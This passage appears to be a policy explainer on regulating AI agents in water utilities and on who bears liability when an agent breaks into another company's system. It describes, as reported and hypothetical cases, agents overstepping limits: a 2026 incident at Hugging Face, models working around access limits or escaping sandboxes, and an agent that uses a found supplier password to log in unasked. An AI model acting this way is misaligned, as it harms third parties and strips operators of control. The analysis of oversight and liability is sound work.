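An advantage of the company-level option is that it can cover models a company never plans to release. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype behind most of the 2026 Hugging Face attack, so a review before release wouldn't have covered it, but a law requiring OpenAI to control its agents at every stage could have.

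A review of the model or the company can't establish whether a water utility's own installation is safe. A model can pass such a review with excellent results and still recommend the wrong dose because a sensor is dirty. Conversely, a model with dangerous hacking abilities might do little harm as an adviser that reads copied data and has no network connection.

Government review of a model is still useful to plant operators because it can test for things they can't, such as a hidden ability to escape a sandbox. The results would help most if operators could see a summary, such as a warning that the model tends to work around access limits. If the results stay classified, the government can use them to decide on a release, but operators can't use them to set permissions.

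Governments could not feasibly conduct a full review of every use, since one model may serve thousands of companies with different tools and permissions. The EU instead has vendors assess their own high-risk systems. Regulators could add an outside check for the few uses in which a mistake could injure people, such as an agent that controls chlorine, and let operators check agents that schedule repairs. Water and electricity regulators would be better suited to run the outside checks than an intelligence agency because they already know these plants.

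### Who is liable when an agent breaks in?

Suppose the water company's agent is looking up a delivery date, finds a supplier's password in a shared folder and uses it to log in to the supplier's stock system. The supplier has to shut the system down for two days to investigate. Nobody at the water company asked for the login or knew about it.

An AI agent can't itself be liable. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that laws impose duties on persons, and that it is unclear how something that isn't a person could break a law. LawAI wants developers to design agents that refuse to take illegal actions, and notes that this first requires defining which laws an agent should follow.

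Criminal law also fits this situation poorly. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally. But the main American hacking statute generally requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and the planner only asked about a delivery. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if managers had known that the agent was using other people's passwords and had told it to continue.

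The supplier would probably have to sue for negligence, which means showing that someone failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the loss. Some courts also limit claims for purely financial losses. Several parties could share the blame, depending on the facts:

| Fact | Whose position it weakens |
|---|---|
| The company gave the agent access to folders it didn't need | The operator |
| The product came with its approval checks switched off | The vendor |
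| Tests had shown that the model uses passwords it finds, and customers weren't told | The developer |
| The supplier had left its password in a folder it shared with customers | The supplier, which may recover less |

A developer's contract may limit what it owes to customers, so the water company could pay the supplier and recover little from the developer. The company should agree with its vendor on who pays before the agent goes live, and keep logs that show which instruction, document or model output led to the login.

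When a developer's own agents break in during a test, as happened at Hugging Face, the developer is also the operator, so no customer shares the blame. Intent is still hard to prove, but negligence is easier to argue if the developer ignored warnings. Crowell & Moring reports that private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and federal regulators are investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively.

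The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for individuals to claim compensation. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and doesn't require an injured person to prove that anyone was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Someone made ill by a wrong chlorine dose could use these rules against the maker of a defective adviser. The supplier in the example couldn't, because the directive compensates only individuals.
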